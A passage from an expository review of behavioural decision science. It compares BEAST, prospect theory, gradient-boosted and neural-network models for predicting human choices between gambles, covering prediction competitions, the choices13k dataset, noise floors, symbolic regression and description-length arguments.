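where N is the number of people behind each observed rate. The subtraction removes the sampling error in the observed rates. With s² = 0.135 and N = 120, for instance, an MSE of 0.0100 corresponds to an ENO of about 15.

The winning model had an ENO of 23.7, so a researcher would need to watch about 24 people face a new problem before their average predicted choices better than the model did. The model used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees (978 in this case), each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the numbers that define the problem, BEAST's prediction for that problem, and features that captured the separate ideas in BEAST, such as how much more often one option pays better than the other.

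A purely behavioural model came second, with an ENO of 22.7. It was a version of BEAST in which the balance between expected values and imagined outcomes depended on whether people had feedback and whether they could lose money. The order of the top two is close to arbitrary, because when Plonsky and colleagues resampled the 60 test problems 10,000 times, the runner-up beat the winner in about 40% of the sets.

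Only one entry used no behavioural theory at all. It reached an ENO of 15.2, came 16th and was significantly worse than the winner.

In the version of the paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning model BEAST-GB. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the boosting changed BEAST's forecasts only moderately. In a 2024 revision of the 2019 paper, Plonsky and colleagues put the winner's completeness at 92.6%. BEAST, with the parameters from CPC15, reached 88.9%. BEAST thus captured almost nine tenths of the predictable variation in group choice rates with six fitted parameters, and the 978 trees in BEAST-GB added less than four percentage points.

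This is good evidence that average choices in this space of problems compress well. But a full description of BEAST is longer than its six numbers, because it must also include the four tools and the rules for combining them. Its designers also knew which anomalies they wanted to reproduce.

### Removing the theory

All seven entries that combined machine learning with behavioural theory used both BEAST's ideas and the predictions of a complete model. Plonsky and colleagues tested whether both were needed by retraining the winning model with only one of them. When they removed BEAST's prediction but kept the features that captured its ideas, completeness fell to 82.8%. When they removed the features but kept the prediction, accuracy also fell. The same happened to the organisers' own combined model, which used a different tree-based method.

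The first of these results is more surprising. The algorithm had the ingredients of BEAST and 210 problems from which to learn how to combine them, yet it predicted worse than BEAST does alone. The problems were too few for it to learn how BEAST's ideas fit together.

The results of CPC15 were similar. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan report that some teams started from the assumptions of prospect theory and tried unsuccessfully to refine the predictions with machine learning, while all the top models shared BEAST's assumptions. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that, on the same test problems, BEAST beat every machine-learning method that did not draw on theory.

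The dominance of BEAST among the entries is weaker evidence than it looks. The top 12 entries in CPC18 all built on BEAST or a close variant, but the organisers had published BEAST's code in several programming languages and provided no comparable version of prospect theory with the data. A team short of time had good reason to start from a strong model that already ran.

### BEAST against prospect theory without feedback

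A direct comparison avoids this difficulty. Prospect theory describes choices between gambles with known probabilities, so Plonsky and colleagues kept only the problems without ambiguity, and only the first five rounds of each. They fitted BEAST's rivals to 182 of these problems and predicted choice rates on 48 others. They then gave each model's predictions, along with the numbers that define each problem, to a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

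| Model | MSE on its own | ENO on its own | ENO as an input to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with softmax | 0.0198 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

In decision by sampling, people count how often an option's payoffs and probabilities are better than the other option's or than amounts they remember. In the priority heuristic, they compare the worst payoffs first and look further only if these are close. The heuristic and the noise-free version of prospect theory always predict choice rates of 0%, 50% or 100%. Both predicted less accurately than a single person's choices would have, which shows how much a theory's accuracy can depend on the softmax choice rule.

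BEAST's error was about half that of the best version of prospect theory. The gap remained in the later revision, when the researchers tuned a boosting algorithm for each model. Completeness was 90% with BEAST as the input and 67% with prospect theory. BEAST was also at a disadvantage because its parameters had to fit choices with feedback too.

Prospect theory predicted best on this set of problems when a loss counted only 1.14 times as much as an equal gain, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. The best-fitting exponent on payoffs was 0.91, which makes the value curve nearly straight.

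In other ways the comparison favoured BEAST. Its simulated people differ from one another, whereas the researchers fitted prospect theory to average choice rates with one set of parameters for everyone. BEAST's noise also shrinks when one option dominates, while a softmax rule applies the same noise to a dominated option as to any other that is worse by the same amount. Prospect theory might close part of the gap if its parameters varied between people and its noise shrank in easy choices.

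### Predicting individuals

In a separate track of CPC18, teams tried to predict individuals' choices instead of the average choice rates discussed so far. The organisers picked 30 people from one of the new experiments and hid each person's choices on five of their 30 problems. To predict these, teams could use the person's 625 choices on the other 25 problems and the choices of at least 90 other people on the same five.

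None of the 12 submissions beat the simplest baseline, which predicted that each person would behave like the average of the others. The baseline's mean squared error was 0.0940, which corresponds to a typical miss of 31 percentage points. The winning submission scored 0.0941 and was little more than another way of calculating the same average.

Some of that error is noise, because each rate the models had to predict was based on only five choices. If those choices were independent, chance could contribute at most 0.25/5 = 0.05 to the MSE. The remaining error, at least 0.044, would then reflect stable behaviour on that problem that the models failed to predict. But independence is a strong assumption when one person faces the same problem five times in a row.

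The result still contrasts sharply with the 90% agreement that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found when students faced the same pair of gambles twice. At least with the methods that teams tried, using hundreds of a person's answers to other questions did not improve on predictions based on the average person's choice.

A later model had a lower error, but an easier test may explain much of the apparent progress. *PsychFM* (Rajan and Miyapuram, 2020) combined BEAST's ideas with a factorisation machine, a method from recommender systems that learns a short list of numbers for each person and each problem. Its MSE was 0.068. The study used its own split of the data and predicted each person's choice rate over all 25 rounds, a less noisy target. A factorisation machine alone scored 0.076 in this test, compared with 0.096 for the one the organisers used as a second baseline.

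### Do people believe the stated odds?

The organisers conclude from the two competitions that people doubt the description of a gamble. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan argue that the description reminds people of similar situations in the past, and they choose whatever worked best in those. In prospect theory, by contrast, people understand and believe the description, and they value each option separately.

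The effect of feedback is the best support for this. A person who believed that the gamble pays 4 with probability 0.8 would learn nothing from watching it pay off, yet people chose it more often after feedback. Rajan and Miyapuram describe a similar case, which they trace to research on choices with feedback. Given 3 for sure or a 10% chance of 32, 68% of people took the 3. At Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, prospect theory favours the gamble, valuing it at 3.93 and the sure amount at 2.63.

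BEAST's accuracy is much weaker support, because nothing in the model represents distrust of stated probabilities or memories from outside the experiment. When the probabilities are known, the first step uses them as stated, and before feedback the unbiased tool draws from them too. The same equations would fit people who fully believe the description but think it through by imagining a couple of outcomes. Even the effect of feedback has other possible explanations, such as people learning how it feels to miss a payoff. An experiment that varied how much people trusted the description would be a better test than any ranking of models.

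### The choice of problems

A competition's winner is the best model for one space of problems, which the organisers chose. In CPC18 they used an algorithm to generate the new problems. It set the difference between the two options' expected values to the average of five random numbers between −20 and 20, so the typical difference was about 5. Random sampling is an improvement on problems that researchers design to make a particular theory fail. But three of CPC18's five organisers had helped to create BEAST and had fitted its parameters to problems from nearly the same space.

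Agassi and Plonsky point out in *Beyond analytic bounds* that a version of cumulative prospect theory came first in a large comparison on other data, which He, Analytis and Bhatia published in 2022. That study left out BEAST, which has to be simulated, because it only included models with an explicit formula for the probability of each choice. Agassi and Plonsky argue that comparisons should include simulated models.

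Plonsky and colleagues later ran BEAST, with its old parameters, on 1,565 problems from that study. People made each choice once, without feedback, between gambles with at most two outcomes. BEAST's completeness was 36%, compared with 93.8% for the best version of prospect theory. BEAST did worse mainly because it gives expected value a large fixed weight, and people in many of these experiments paid little attention to expected value. BEAST still ordered the problems well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and the observed choice rates.

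Prospect theory had an advantage here like BEAST's in CPC18, because its parameters came from people in the same experiments and BEAST's did not. Together, the two results show that a short model can predict average choices very well in one family of problems and badly in another, and that neither theory can be called the best general model of risky choice.

### Explanation and prediction

Citations of prospect theory have kept rising since the CPC15 results appeared in 2017. One defence is that Kahneman and Tversky built the theory to help people understand choices, so a poor score in a forecasting contest is irrelevant. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan see some merit in this but ask what anyone can learn from deeply understanding models that consistently predict badly.

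Both positions have problems. "Consistently" is too strong for a theory that was 92% complete on the Zurich valuations and almost 94% complete on the data above. The defence also fits poorly with the theory's history as Erev and colleagues describe it. By 1979, experiments had documented departures from rational choice in opposite directions, and it was hard to predict which would matter in a given situation. They present prospect theory as Kahneman and Tversky's answer to that prediction problem.

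Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan favour a simpler explanation for the theory's popularity, which is that researchers who have mastered one family of models gain little at first from learning another. They also accept that a complex machine-learning winner may teach us little about psychology. One remedy they suggest is a contest in which each team describes its model on a single page. Independent judges would use only that page to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well if the judges could do this and the predictions matched what people did.

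### Too few problems for machine learning

The entry without theory may have done poorly because 210 problems are too few, rather than because machine learning is badly suited to predicting human choice. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, a paper by the winning team, supports this explanation. It argues that flexible models overfit small, noisy datasets, and it attributes the team's success in CPC18 partly to a larger training set than in CPC15.

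The team also trained a neural network in two stages. The network first learned to imitate BEAST on a large set of artificial problems, and the team then fine-tuned it on the real choices in CPC18's 210 training problems. Its MSE on the test problems was 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the winning entry, although the test data were public by then, so this was not a blind test. The finished network needed only the raw payoffs and probabilities as input, which shows that a network can represent the structure in these choices without hand-made features. With so few training problems, however, it first had to learn that structure from a theory.

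## What do neural networks find in large sets of risky choices?

The CPC18 entry without behavioural theory was trained on only 210 problems. The team that won the competition then collected choices13k, a dataset with almost 50 times as many problems as the whole of CPC18. With this much data, researchers could train flexible models without a theory and measure how much each assumption in a theory reduces predictive accuracy.

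### How choices13k was collected

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* describes a set of 13,006 choice problems, picked at random from about 100,000 generated with the algorithm from CPC15. Option A has at most two outcomes, while option B can have up to ten. In one problem, B paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 or 48 with probability 0.1 each, and 50 with probability 0.2, so its expected value was 19.8. After choosing B and gaining 50, a participant saw that A would have paid 16.

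Plonsky and colleagues describe the closely related CPC18 algorithm. It draws option A's expected value from the range −10 to 30 and makes A a sure payment 40% of the time. Otherwise, it picks a probability from a list of 14 values between 0.01 and 1 and finds payoffs that give that expected value. It builds B in a similar way, around an expected value near A's, and discards any problem with a payoff above 256 or below −50.

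The participants took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person faced 20 problems, 16 with feedback and four without, and made five choices in each. They earned $0.75 plus 10% of the payoff from one randomly selected problem. If that payoff was negative, the bonus was zero, so losing 50 cost a participant no more than losing 1. This makes the dataset weaker evidence about how people treat losses than gains.

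The team excluded people who chose the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials, which left about 16 people per problem. The published total is 242,879 judgments, or about 19 per problem, so a "judgment" seems to mean one person's five choices in one problem.

Most later analyses use the 9,831 problems left after Peterson and colleagues dropped those with hidden probabilities and those without feedback. In these problems, people saw after every choice what both options had paid, so only the first of the five choices came before any feedback. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory has a mechanism for learning from feedback.

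### A ladder of assumptions

To test expected utility, a theorist normally has to propose a formula for the utility curve u. If the theory then predicts badly, either the theory or the formula could be wrong. Peterson and colleagues removed this ambiguity by letting a neural network learn the curve while keeping the rest of the theory fixed. They then dropped the theory's other assumptions one at a time, and averaged each model's held-out results over 50 random splits of the problems.

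The table shows the four steps. The last column is the share of problems in which a model correctly predicted which option most people chose.

| Model | Formula | Assumption dropped | Majorities predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned utility | V(A) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) | Payoffs count at face value | 81.41% |
| Learned utility and probability weights | V(A) = Σ w(pᵢ)u(xᵢ) | Probabilities count at face value | 82.33% |
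| Free valuation of each gamble | V(A) = f(A) | Value is a sum over outcomes | – |
| Valuation that sees both gambles | P(A) = g(A, B) | Value ignores the other gamble | 84.81% |

In the first three models, a softmax choice rule turns the two values into a choice rate. The fourth is an ordinary neural network that takes every payoff and probability as input and returns a choice rate directly. Peterson and colleagues call it the context-dependent model.

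Prediction error fell at every step. Adding learned probability weights to learned utility reduced it the least, free valuation reduced it further by a larger amount, and the largest reduction came from the context-dependent network, which takes both gambles as input. The gains in predicting which gamble the majority chose were modest. Out of 1,000 test problems, learned probability weights predicted the majority's choice correctly in about nine more than learned utility did, and the context-dependent network did so in about 25 more than learned probability weights.

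The networks also confirmed much of what theorists had proposed. Like the classic utility curves, the learned curve flattens as payoffs grow and differs between gains and losses. It predicted choices better than any of the formulas people had devised, but needed about a quarter of the data to do so. The learned weighting function, which mildly overweights unlikely events, needed about a fifth.

A large dataset can also change which theory looks best. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, beat the simpler original when the models had only as much training data as earlier experiments provided. With more data, the original did slightly better. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the cumulative version became popular partly because datasets were small. They also tested 21 other well-known theories, and none outperformed prospect theory.

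### Why seeing both gambles helps

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value people place on a gamble depends on what it is competing with. To find out which information matters, they built models that keep the formula of prospect theory but let u and w change with the problem:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁) w(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the information the curves can depend on. Letting u depend on the other payoffs within the same gamble barely improved prediction, but letting it depend on the payoffs of both gambles reduced the error markedly. Letting w depend on the probabilities in both gambles added little more. A version in which both curves could depend on all the payoffs and probabilities did no better, probably because it had about twice as many parameters as the context-dependent network.

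So most of the structure that the classic formulas miss is in how the two gambles' payoffs compare. The formulas did worst when every outcome of one gamble beat every outcome of the other, and when the choice was between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

The first kind shows why the inference to context-dependent values is weaker than it seems. Suppose half of all people prefer a gamble to a sure 10, while 98% prefer a sure 11 to a sure 10. A softmax rule with one value per option must give the gamble and the sure 10 the same value, so it predicts that 98% will also choose the sure 11 over the gamble. Far fewer would, because someone who values the gamble at 15 would still choose it.

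People in this example differ in how much they like the gamble, and hardly anyone turns down a free extra unit of money, but nobody's valuation changes with the alternative. A model fitted to pooled choice rates would still need both options as input to predict them. The gain from 82.33% to 84.81% therefore combines at least three effects: valuations that shift with the alternative, differences between people, and errors that become rarer when the right answer is obvious.

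Peterson and colleagues have some evidence that differences between people are not the whole explanation. They collected a second dataset of 1,000 problems from new participants and found similar results when they evaluated the models on individuals.

### A mixture of theories

The context-dependent network predicts well but is hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues therefore used its advantage over the classic theories as a guide to building a more readable model, which they call a mixture of theories. It has two utility curves and two weighting functions, and blends each pair:

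u(x) = a·u₁(x) + (1 − a)·u₂(x)

w(p) = b·w₁(p) + (1 − b)·w₂(p)

The blending weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for each problem. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips the valuation and predicts the same learned choice rate for all such problems.

Peterson and colleagues did not specify what the four curves should look like, but the fitted ones are familiar:

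| Component | Shape after training | Best predictors of which one applies |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | Treats gains and losses symmetrically | Largest payoff, smallest payoff, spread of payoffs |
| u₂ | Losses count for more than gains | Largest payoff, smallest payoff, spread of payoffs |
| w₁ | Probabilities count at face value | Smallest payoff, number of possible losses |
| w₂ | Low probabilities count for too much | Smallest payoff, number of possible losses |

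With u₁ and w₁, the model is a form of expected utility, and with u₂ and w₂, it is close to classic prospect theory. So loss aversion and the overweighting of rare events appear in this dataset, but they matter much more in some problems than in others. A single curve fitted to every problem averages over these differences, which may help explain why the fitted distortions in earlier comparisons were often mild.

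The mixture correctly predicted the majority choice in 84.15% of problems. Its prediction error was slightly lower than the context-dependent network's, and it needed less data to reach that level. A version whose blending networks received only the payoffs, without the probabilities, did about as well.

This is good evidence that the curves can be described briefly, but the rule for choosing between them is contained in two neural networks. The table lists what those networks respond to most, but it doesn't give a rule that someone could apply by hand. Whether the whole model is compact depends on whether a short formula could replace the networks.

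### Learning from a theory first

Neural networks need many examples because they start with almost no assumptions about how the inputs combine. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* supplies those assumptions by first training the network on BEAST's predictions for the 100,000 problems the team had generated. The team then continued the training on real choices in very small steps, so that the network adjusted what it had learned without overwriting it. This method produced the team's improved score on CPC18.

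Pretraining helped most on the smallest dataset, CPC15, which had 90 training problems. An ordinary network that received only the raw description of each problem had a mean squared error of 0.0739, compared with 0.0053 for a pretrained network and 0.0088 for the competition's winner.

The team set aside a fifth of the problems in choices13k for testing and varied the amount of real data by training on 1% to 100% of the rest. With 1%, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for the network without pretraining. The table shows how the pretrained network's advantage shrank as the amount of real data grew.

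| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in MSE from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With all the data, the two errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. The network had learned from human choices nearly everything useful that it could have learned from BEAST, although pretraining still sped up training. Data from a few thousand problems can therefore replace the theory, at least for problems from this generator.

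The dataset also shows how much the type of model matters. On the full set of 13,006 problems, the team's baselines had these errors:

| Model | MSE |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0402 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0227 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0216 |
| Random forest | 0.0141 |
| Neural network | 0.0103 |
| Sparse neural network | 0.0091 |

Linear regression does badly because it can only add up its inputs, while even expected value requires multiplying payoffs by probabilities. The sparse network's training procedure repeatedly removes weak connections and tries new ones. The network ended with fewer than 10,000 parameters but predicted better than the best fully connected network, which had about 100,000. The smaller network may have done better because 10,000 problems are still few for training a large one.

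A large test set also makes a model's measured error more reliable. When the team repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems from choices13k, BEAST's measured error varied widely between samples. With about 6,500 problems, it was much more stable. This is another reason to give little weight to small differences between the competition entries.

A behavioural model can only label pretraining problems that it can take as input. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies gambles described in words, such as an option that appeals to people who seek a larger gain. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, so the researchers had it label 20,000 problems stated in numbers and pretrained their models on those.

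### BEAST-GB on choices13k

BEAST-GB, the winner of CPC18, takes BEAST's prediction and ideas as inputs instead. Plonsky and colleagues trained it on the same 9,831 problems that Peterson and colleagues used, and tested it with the same procedure.

BEAST-GB's error was 0.00842, compared with 0.0113 for the context-dependent network. In the 2024 revision of the paper, its completeness is 96.2%. In the version published in 2025, Plonsky and colleagues still conclude that BEAST-GB predicts more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data.

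BEAST-GB also needed very little data. When trained on 2% of the training set, or 176 problems, it had an error of 0.0111, slightly lower than that of a network trained on about 50 times as many problems. But it had a head start, because BEAST had already been fitted to 90 problems from the same generator.

To find out what the theory contributed, Plonsky and colleagues removed parts of it and retrained the model on the full training set.

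| Model | MSE |
|---|---|
| BEAST-GB | 0.00842 |
| Without BEAST's prediction | 0.00856 |
| Without the psychological features | 0.00877 |
| Without either | 0.00915 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0113 |

Removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference. In CPC18, with 210 training problems, the same change had lowered completeness by almost ten points. With about 8,850 problems, the algorithm could learn how to combine BEAST's ideas. Removing the psychological features did make a significant difference, so even this dataset was too small for the algorithm to learn all of those ideas from the data alone.

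The last two rows of the table complicate the claim that theory beat neural networks. Boosted trees without any input from BEAST kept about three quarters of BEAST-GB's lead over the network. That part of the lead must come from the learning algorithm and a few simple inputs, such as the difference between the options' expected values, which the network had to compute itself. The sparse network's error of 0.0091 also suggests that better networks are possible, though it was measured on all 13,006 problems and so is not directly comparable with the other network's error.

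BEAST on its own reached only 65.8% completeness with its original parameters, down from 88.9% in CPC18. Both datasets draw their problems from nearly the same space, so the change of participants and setting probably explains much of the drop. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST fell behind their network as the training data grew. But a version of BEAST adapted to large datasets and refitted to choices13k reached 88.3%, about as good as the context-dependent network. This shows that BEAST's ideas can predict choices about as well as the network does once its parameters suit the new participants.

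### The noise floor

How much room remains for improvement depends on the irreducible noise in the observed choice rates. About 16 people made five choices each in every problem, which gives 80 choices. If all 80 were independent, the noise floor for a problem with a true rate of 50% would be

0.25/80 ≈ 0.0031

If each person simply repeated their first choice, there would be only 16 independent observations, and the floor would be

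0.25/16 ≈ 0.0156

Most problems have rates further from 50%, which lowers both figures. Both can be estimated from the reported scores. BEAST-GB had an error of 0.00842 and was 96.2% complete. Refitted BEAST was 88.3% complete and performed about as well as the context-dependent network, whose error was 0.0113. A difference of 7.9 points in completeness therefore corresponds to about 0.0029 in error, and the full scale from 0 to 100% corresponds to about 0.0365. By this estimate, always guessing 50% gives an error of about 0.0435, and the floor that Plonsky and colleagues used is about 0.0070.

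Their floor is the average squared standard error of the observed rates. They treat each person's average over five choices, which can be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, as one observation. This allows for any amount of agreement between a person's choices. The table compares this floor with the floors for the two extremes of agreement, after adjusting those two for the spread of rates.

| Assumption about one person's five choices | Equivalent independent choices | Noise floor | Implied completeness of BEAST-GB |
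|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 0.0026 | 86% |
| As correlated as in the data | about 30 | 0.0070 | 96% |
| Identical | 16 | 0.0138 | 118% |

The last row is impossible, because no model can keep beating a perfect one on new problems. People must therefore have varied their choices within a problem. The first row is unrealistic because it ignores stable differences between people. The middle estimate is the most credible, and it hardly depends on the reconstruction above. If guessing had an error of 0.040 or 0.050 instead of 0.0435, the floor would be 0.0072 or 0.0068.

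On this estimate, BEAST-GB's avoidable error is about 0.0014. The square root of that is 0.037, so the model's predictions typically differ from the population's true choice rate by about four percentage points. The context-dependent network's predictions differ by about six and a half points. If the choices were independent, BEAST-GB's typical error would be nearly eight points, and much more structure would be left to find.

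Chance also limits how often a model can predict the majority choice, because it decides which option most of the 16 people choose when the true rate is close to 50%. If true rates followed a normal distribution around 50%, a perfect model would predict the observed majority in about 87% of problems. The same approximation gives 83% for the context-dependent network, which actually scored 84.81%, so the real limit may be a point or two higher. Even so, the learned utility curve, at 81.41%, was within about eight points of the best possible score.

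Models can explain more than 90% of the variance in choice rates even though single choices are very random, largely because averaging over 80 choices removes most of the randomness before any model is applied. Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find this level of accuracy surprising, but much of the surprise comes from not distinguishing choice rates from single choices.

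Always predicting 50% for a single choice gives a squared error of 0.25. A perfect model of choice rates would lower this error by 0.0365, or about 15%, and BEAST-GB achieves 96% of that rather small reduction. Recording single choices would still take almost 0.9 bits per choice, even if the true rate in every problem were known.

Some of the remaining error comes from differences between people. A floor of 0.0070 implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two choices by the same person in the same problem. If so, the total of 0.25 divides roughly as follows:

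| Source of variation | Squared error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between problems | 0.037 | 15% |
| Differences between people facing the same problem | 0.087 | 35% |
| Variation within one person's choices | 0.126 | 50% |

These shares assume exactly 16 people per problem, and problems with fewer people would make the correlation somewhat lower. People also made their five choices in a row, so habit or one memorable outcome could make them repeat a choice without any lasting preference. Still, the second row appears to be more than twice as large as the first, which is the one every model on the ladder is meant to explain.

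### What flexibility, data and theory each add

Theory is most useful when data are scarce. BEAST closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect model before it was fitted to any choices from this dataset. With its help, 176 problems were enough to match a network trained on thousands. Scarce data are the more common situation, since researchers have at most a few hundred data points for most questions about human decisions. Theory also guided the researchers' search, since the mixture of theories combines curves that economists and psychologists had already proposed.

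The strongest evidence for flexible models comes from large datasets. With about 10,000 problems, a pretrained network and one without pretraining performed equally well. Boosted trees reached about 94% completeness without BEAST, and adding the theory raised that by only about two percentage points. The networks also showed that formulas valuing each gamble separately cannot reproduce how choice rates change when a gamble is paired with different alternatives, a weakness that decades of smaller experiments had left unresolved. Peterson and colleagues argue that small datasets have kept psychological theories too simple, and that theories will need to become more complex as data grow.

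The refitted BEAST is a reason to doubt that much more complexity is necessary. It matched the unconstrained network, and BEAST-GB improved on it by only eight points of completeness, using 1,900 decision trees, each up to six levels deep. The lower error would save about 0.01 bits per choice, or roughly 8,000 bits over the dataset's 790,000 or so choices. That leaves about four bits per tree, far too few to describe one, so including the trees would make a compressed description of these choices longer. They are still worth having for someone who only wants accurate forecasts.

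## How short can a model be and still predict well?

The expected value formula fits on one line. BEAST-GB predicts much better but uses 1,900 decision trees. Researchers can find out how much extra length improves accuracy by having a computer search through formulas of many lengths.

### Searching for formulas

In ordinary regression, a researcher writes a formula and a computer fits its constants, but in symbolic regression the computer also searches for the formula. The researcher supplies inputs and operations, such as addition and powers, and an algorithm combines them into short formulas that fit the data. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, so any search covers only a small part of them.

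In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang built a search method for their own experiment on investment choices and also tried it on 8,931 problems from choices13k. The inputs are four lists, namely the payoffs and the probabilities of options A and B. Each formula produces a score, and a softmax choice rule turns the score into a choice rate. The search repeats four steps:

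1. An algorithm breeds new formulas by swapping parts between two existing ones, then changes an operation, a constant or a whole branch of each.
2. It favours formulas that no other formula beats on both length and fit. An optimiser then fine-tunes their constants.
3. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the best formulas and the three problems that they predict worst, and suggests an improved version of each formula.
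4. The language model also proposes new formulas based on ideas that the search has not yet explored.

The result is a set of formulas that get more accurate as they get longer, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how much an extra symbol must improve accuracy to justify including it.

Hong and colleagues report that the search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. This is weaker support for the theories than an independent discovery would be, because the researchers told the language model to act as an expert in models of decision-making, and its training data almost certainly included descriptions of prospect theory.

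The operations also favour the classic theories. One of them multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the products, so the expected value of a ten-outcome gamble takes three symbols instead of the 39 needed with only ordinary multiplication and addition. PySR, a leading symbolic regression program, made little progress on the same problems when it received each one as up to 36 separate numbers.

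### Accuracy and length on choices13k

The table lists five of the formulas. Length is the number of symbols in the formula, and error is measured on problems that the search did not use.

| Formula | Symbols | Fitted constants | MSE | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 1 | 0.0488 | 50.4% |
| Expected value | 10 | 2 | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| Expected utility | 14 | 4 | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
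| Prospect theory | 30 | 8 | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Best formula found | 38 | 10 | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the expected values of both options. An eight-symbol formula that uses only option B has an error of 0.0459, barely better than a constant. With two more symbols, a formula can compare both expected values, and the error falls to 0.0256. Further gains are smaller and take more symbols. Raising payoffs to a power lowers the error by 0.0035, and raising probabilities to a power as well, which brings the formula to 18 symbols, lowers it by another 0.0013. The more elaborate weighting function in the 30-symbol version of prospect theory adds 12 symbols and lowers the error by only 0.0008 more.

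The longest formula compares the gambles twice, with one set of constants for A's lead over B and another for B's lead over A. It has the lowest error in predicting choice rates but correctly predicts fewer majority choices than prospect theory.

These formulas are looser than the theories they are named after. In textbook expected utility, one curve applies to every payoff, but here A and B each have their own exponent and multiplier. In choices13k, A has at most two outcomes and B can have ten, so the extra constants can capture a general like or dislike of complicated gambles. One formula on the list treats the two options alike. It raises the difference between their expected values to a power, and has 12 symbols and an error of 0.0247.

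### Counting the bits

Hong and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the average amount of information needed to record one choice using a model's probabilities. They give it in nats, which can be divided by 0.693 to get bits. The constant has a cross-entropy of 0.6931 nats, or one bit per choice. The best formula has 0.6312 nats, or 0.911 bits, which is about 0.09 bits less than the constant.

At roughly 50 choices per problem, the dataset has about 446,550 choices, so the best formula saves almost 40,000 bits. Writing the formula down takes far fewer bits. If there are 16 possible symbols, each symbol takes four bits. A constant usually takes ½ log₂ n bits for n choices, or 9.4 bits here, because more data makes more precision useful.

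| Formula | Bits per choice | Bits saved | Bits to write the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.932 | 30,500 | 60 |
| Expected utility | 0.921 | 35,200 | 90 |
| Prospect theory | 0.914 | 38,200 | 200 |
| Best formula found | 0.911 | 39,900 | 250 |

Expected value alone gives about three quarters of the largest saving with a quarter of the symbols. But the best formula has the shortest total description, because it is 50 bits longer than prospect theory and saves about 1,700 bits in describing the choices. With fewer than about 12,000 choices, prospect theory has a shorter total description than the best formula, and expected value saves nothing until there are about 700. An experimenter with a few hundred choices may therefore have good statistical reasons to prefer a simpler theory, even if the longer one is more accurate.

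Limited computing resources restricted how many formulas the search could try, and the researchers expect that more predictive ones exist. If the noise floor is close to the 0.0070 estimated for a similar set of problems, the best formula has an avoidable error of about 0.012. Removing that error would save about 16,000 more bits. A formula could be 200 symbols longer and still be worth its length if it saved a tenth of those bits.

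### Formulas against networks

Neural networks reach lower errors on choices13k than the best formula, which had an MSE of 0.0190. The context-dependent network had an MSE of 0.0113 on 9,831 problems, and the sparse network had 0.0091 on all 13,006. The formula was tested on a different subset, with a different split between training and test problems. The subsets also differ in difficulty. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.0488 on the formulas' problems and an estimated 0.0435 on the context-dependent network's. The formula's error is 39% of the error from guessing and the context-dependent network's is about 26%, so the network probably does predict better, though its advantage is smaller than it appears from the raw errors.

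The 30-symbol version of prospect theory correctly predicted 82.4% of majority choices, and the network that learned its own utility and weighting curves predicted 82.33%. This is effectively a tie, although Hong and colleagues present it as an improvement, because chance could easily move either score by almost a percentage point even with 2,000 test problems. The tie suggests that 30 symbols and eight constants can express almost everything in the curves the network learned from thousands of problems.

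### What a network costs

A formula's length is easy to count, but a network has no obvious equivalent. Writing down all of the sparse network's weights, just under 10,000 at 9.8 bits each, would take about 98,000 bits. In the formulas' results, each reduction of 0.01 in MSE saves about 0.03 bits per choice. At that rate, the network's predictions save about 86,000 bits on its training data, which is less than the weights take, so the network would seem to compress nothing.

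A list of exact weights overstates the network's length because it contains a great deal of irrelevant detail. Rounding most of the weights would hardly change the network's predictions, and renumbering its hidden units would not change them at all. The weights are also largely a product of the data, since anyone with the same choice data, training procedure and random starting point could recompute them.

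Sequential coding avoids writing the weights down. The sender and the receiver both start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first choice with the model's initial probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They then encode the second choice with the updated probabilities, and so on. The total length is

L = −Σ log₂ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th choice. A model that needs many examples pays for them through poor early predictions.

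If 70 of 100 choices are for option A, stating the rate first and then encoding the choices takes about 95 bits. A sequential coder that predicts A with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2), where a is the number of A choices among the n choices so far, uses 91 bits in total and doesn't need to state the rate.

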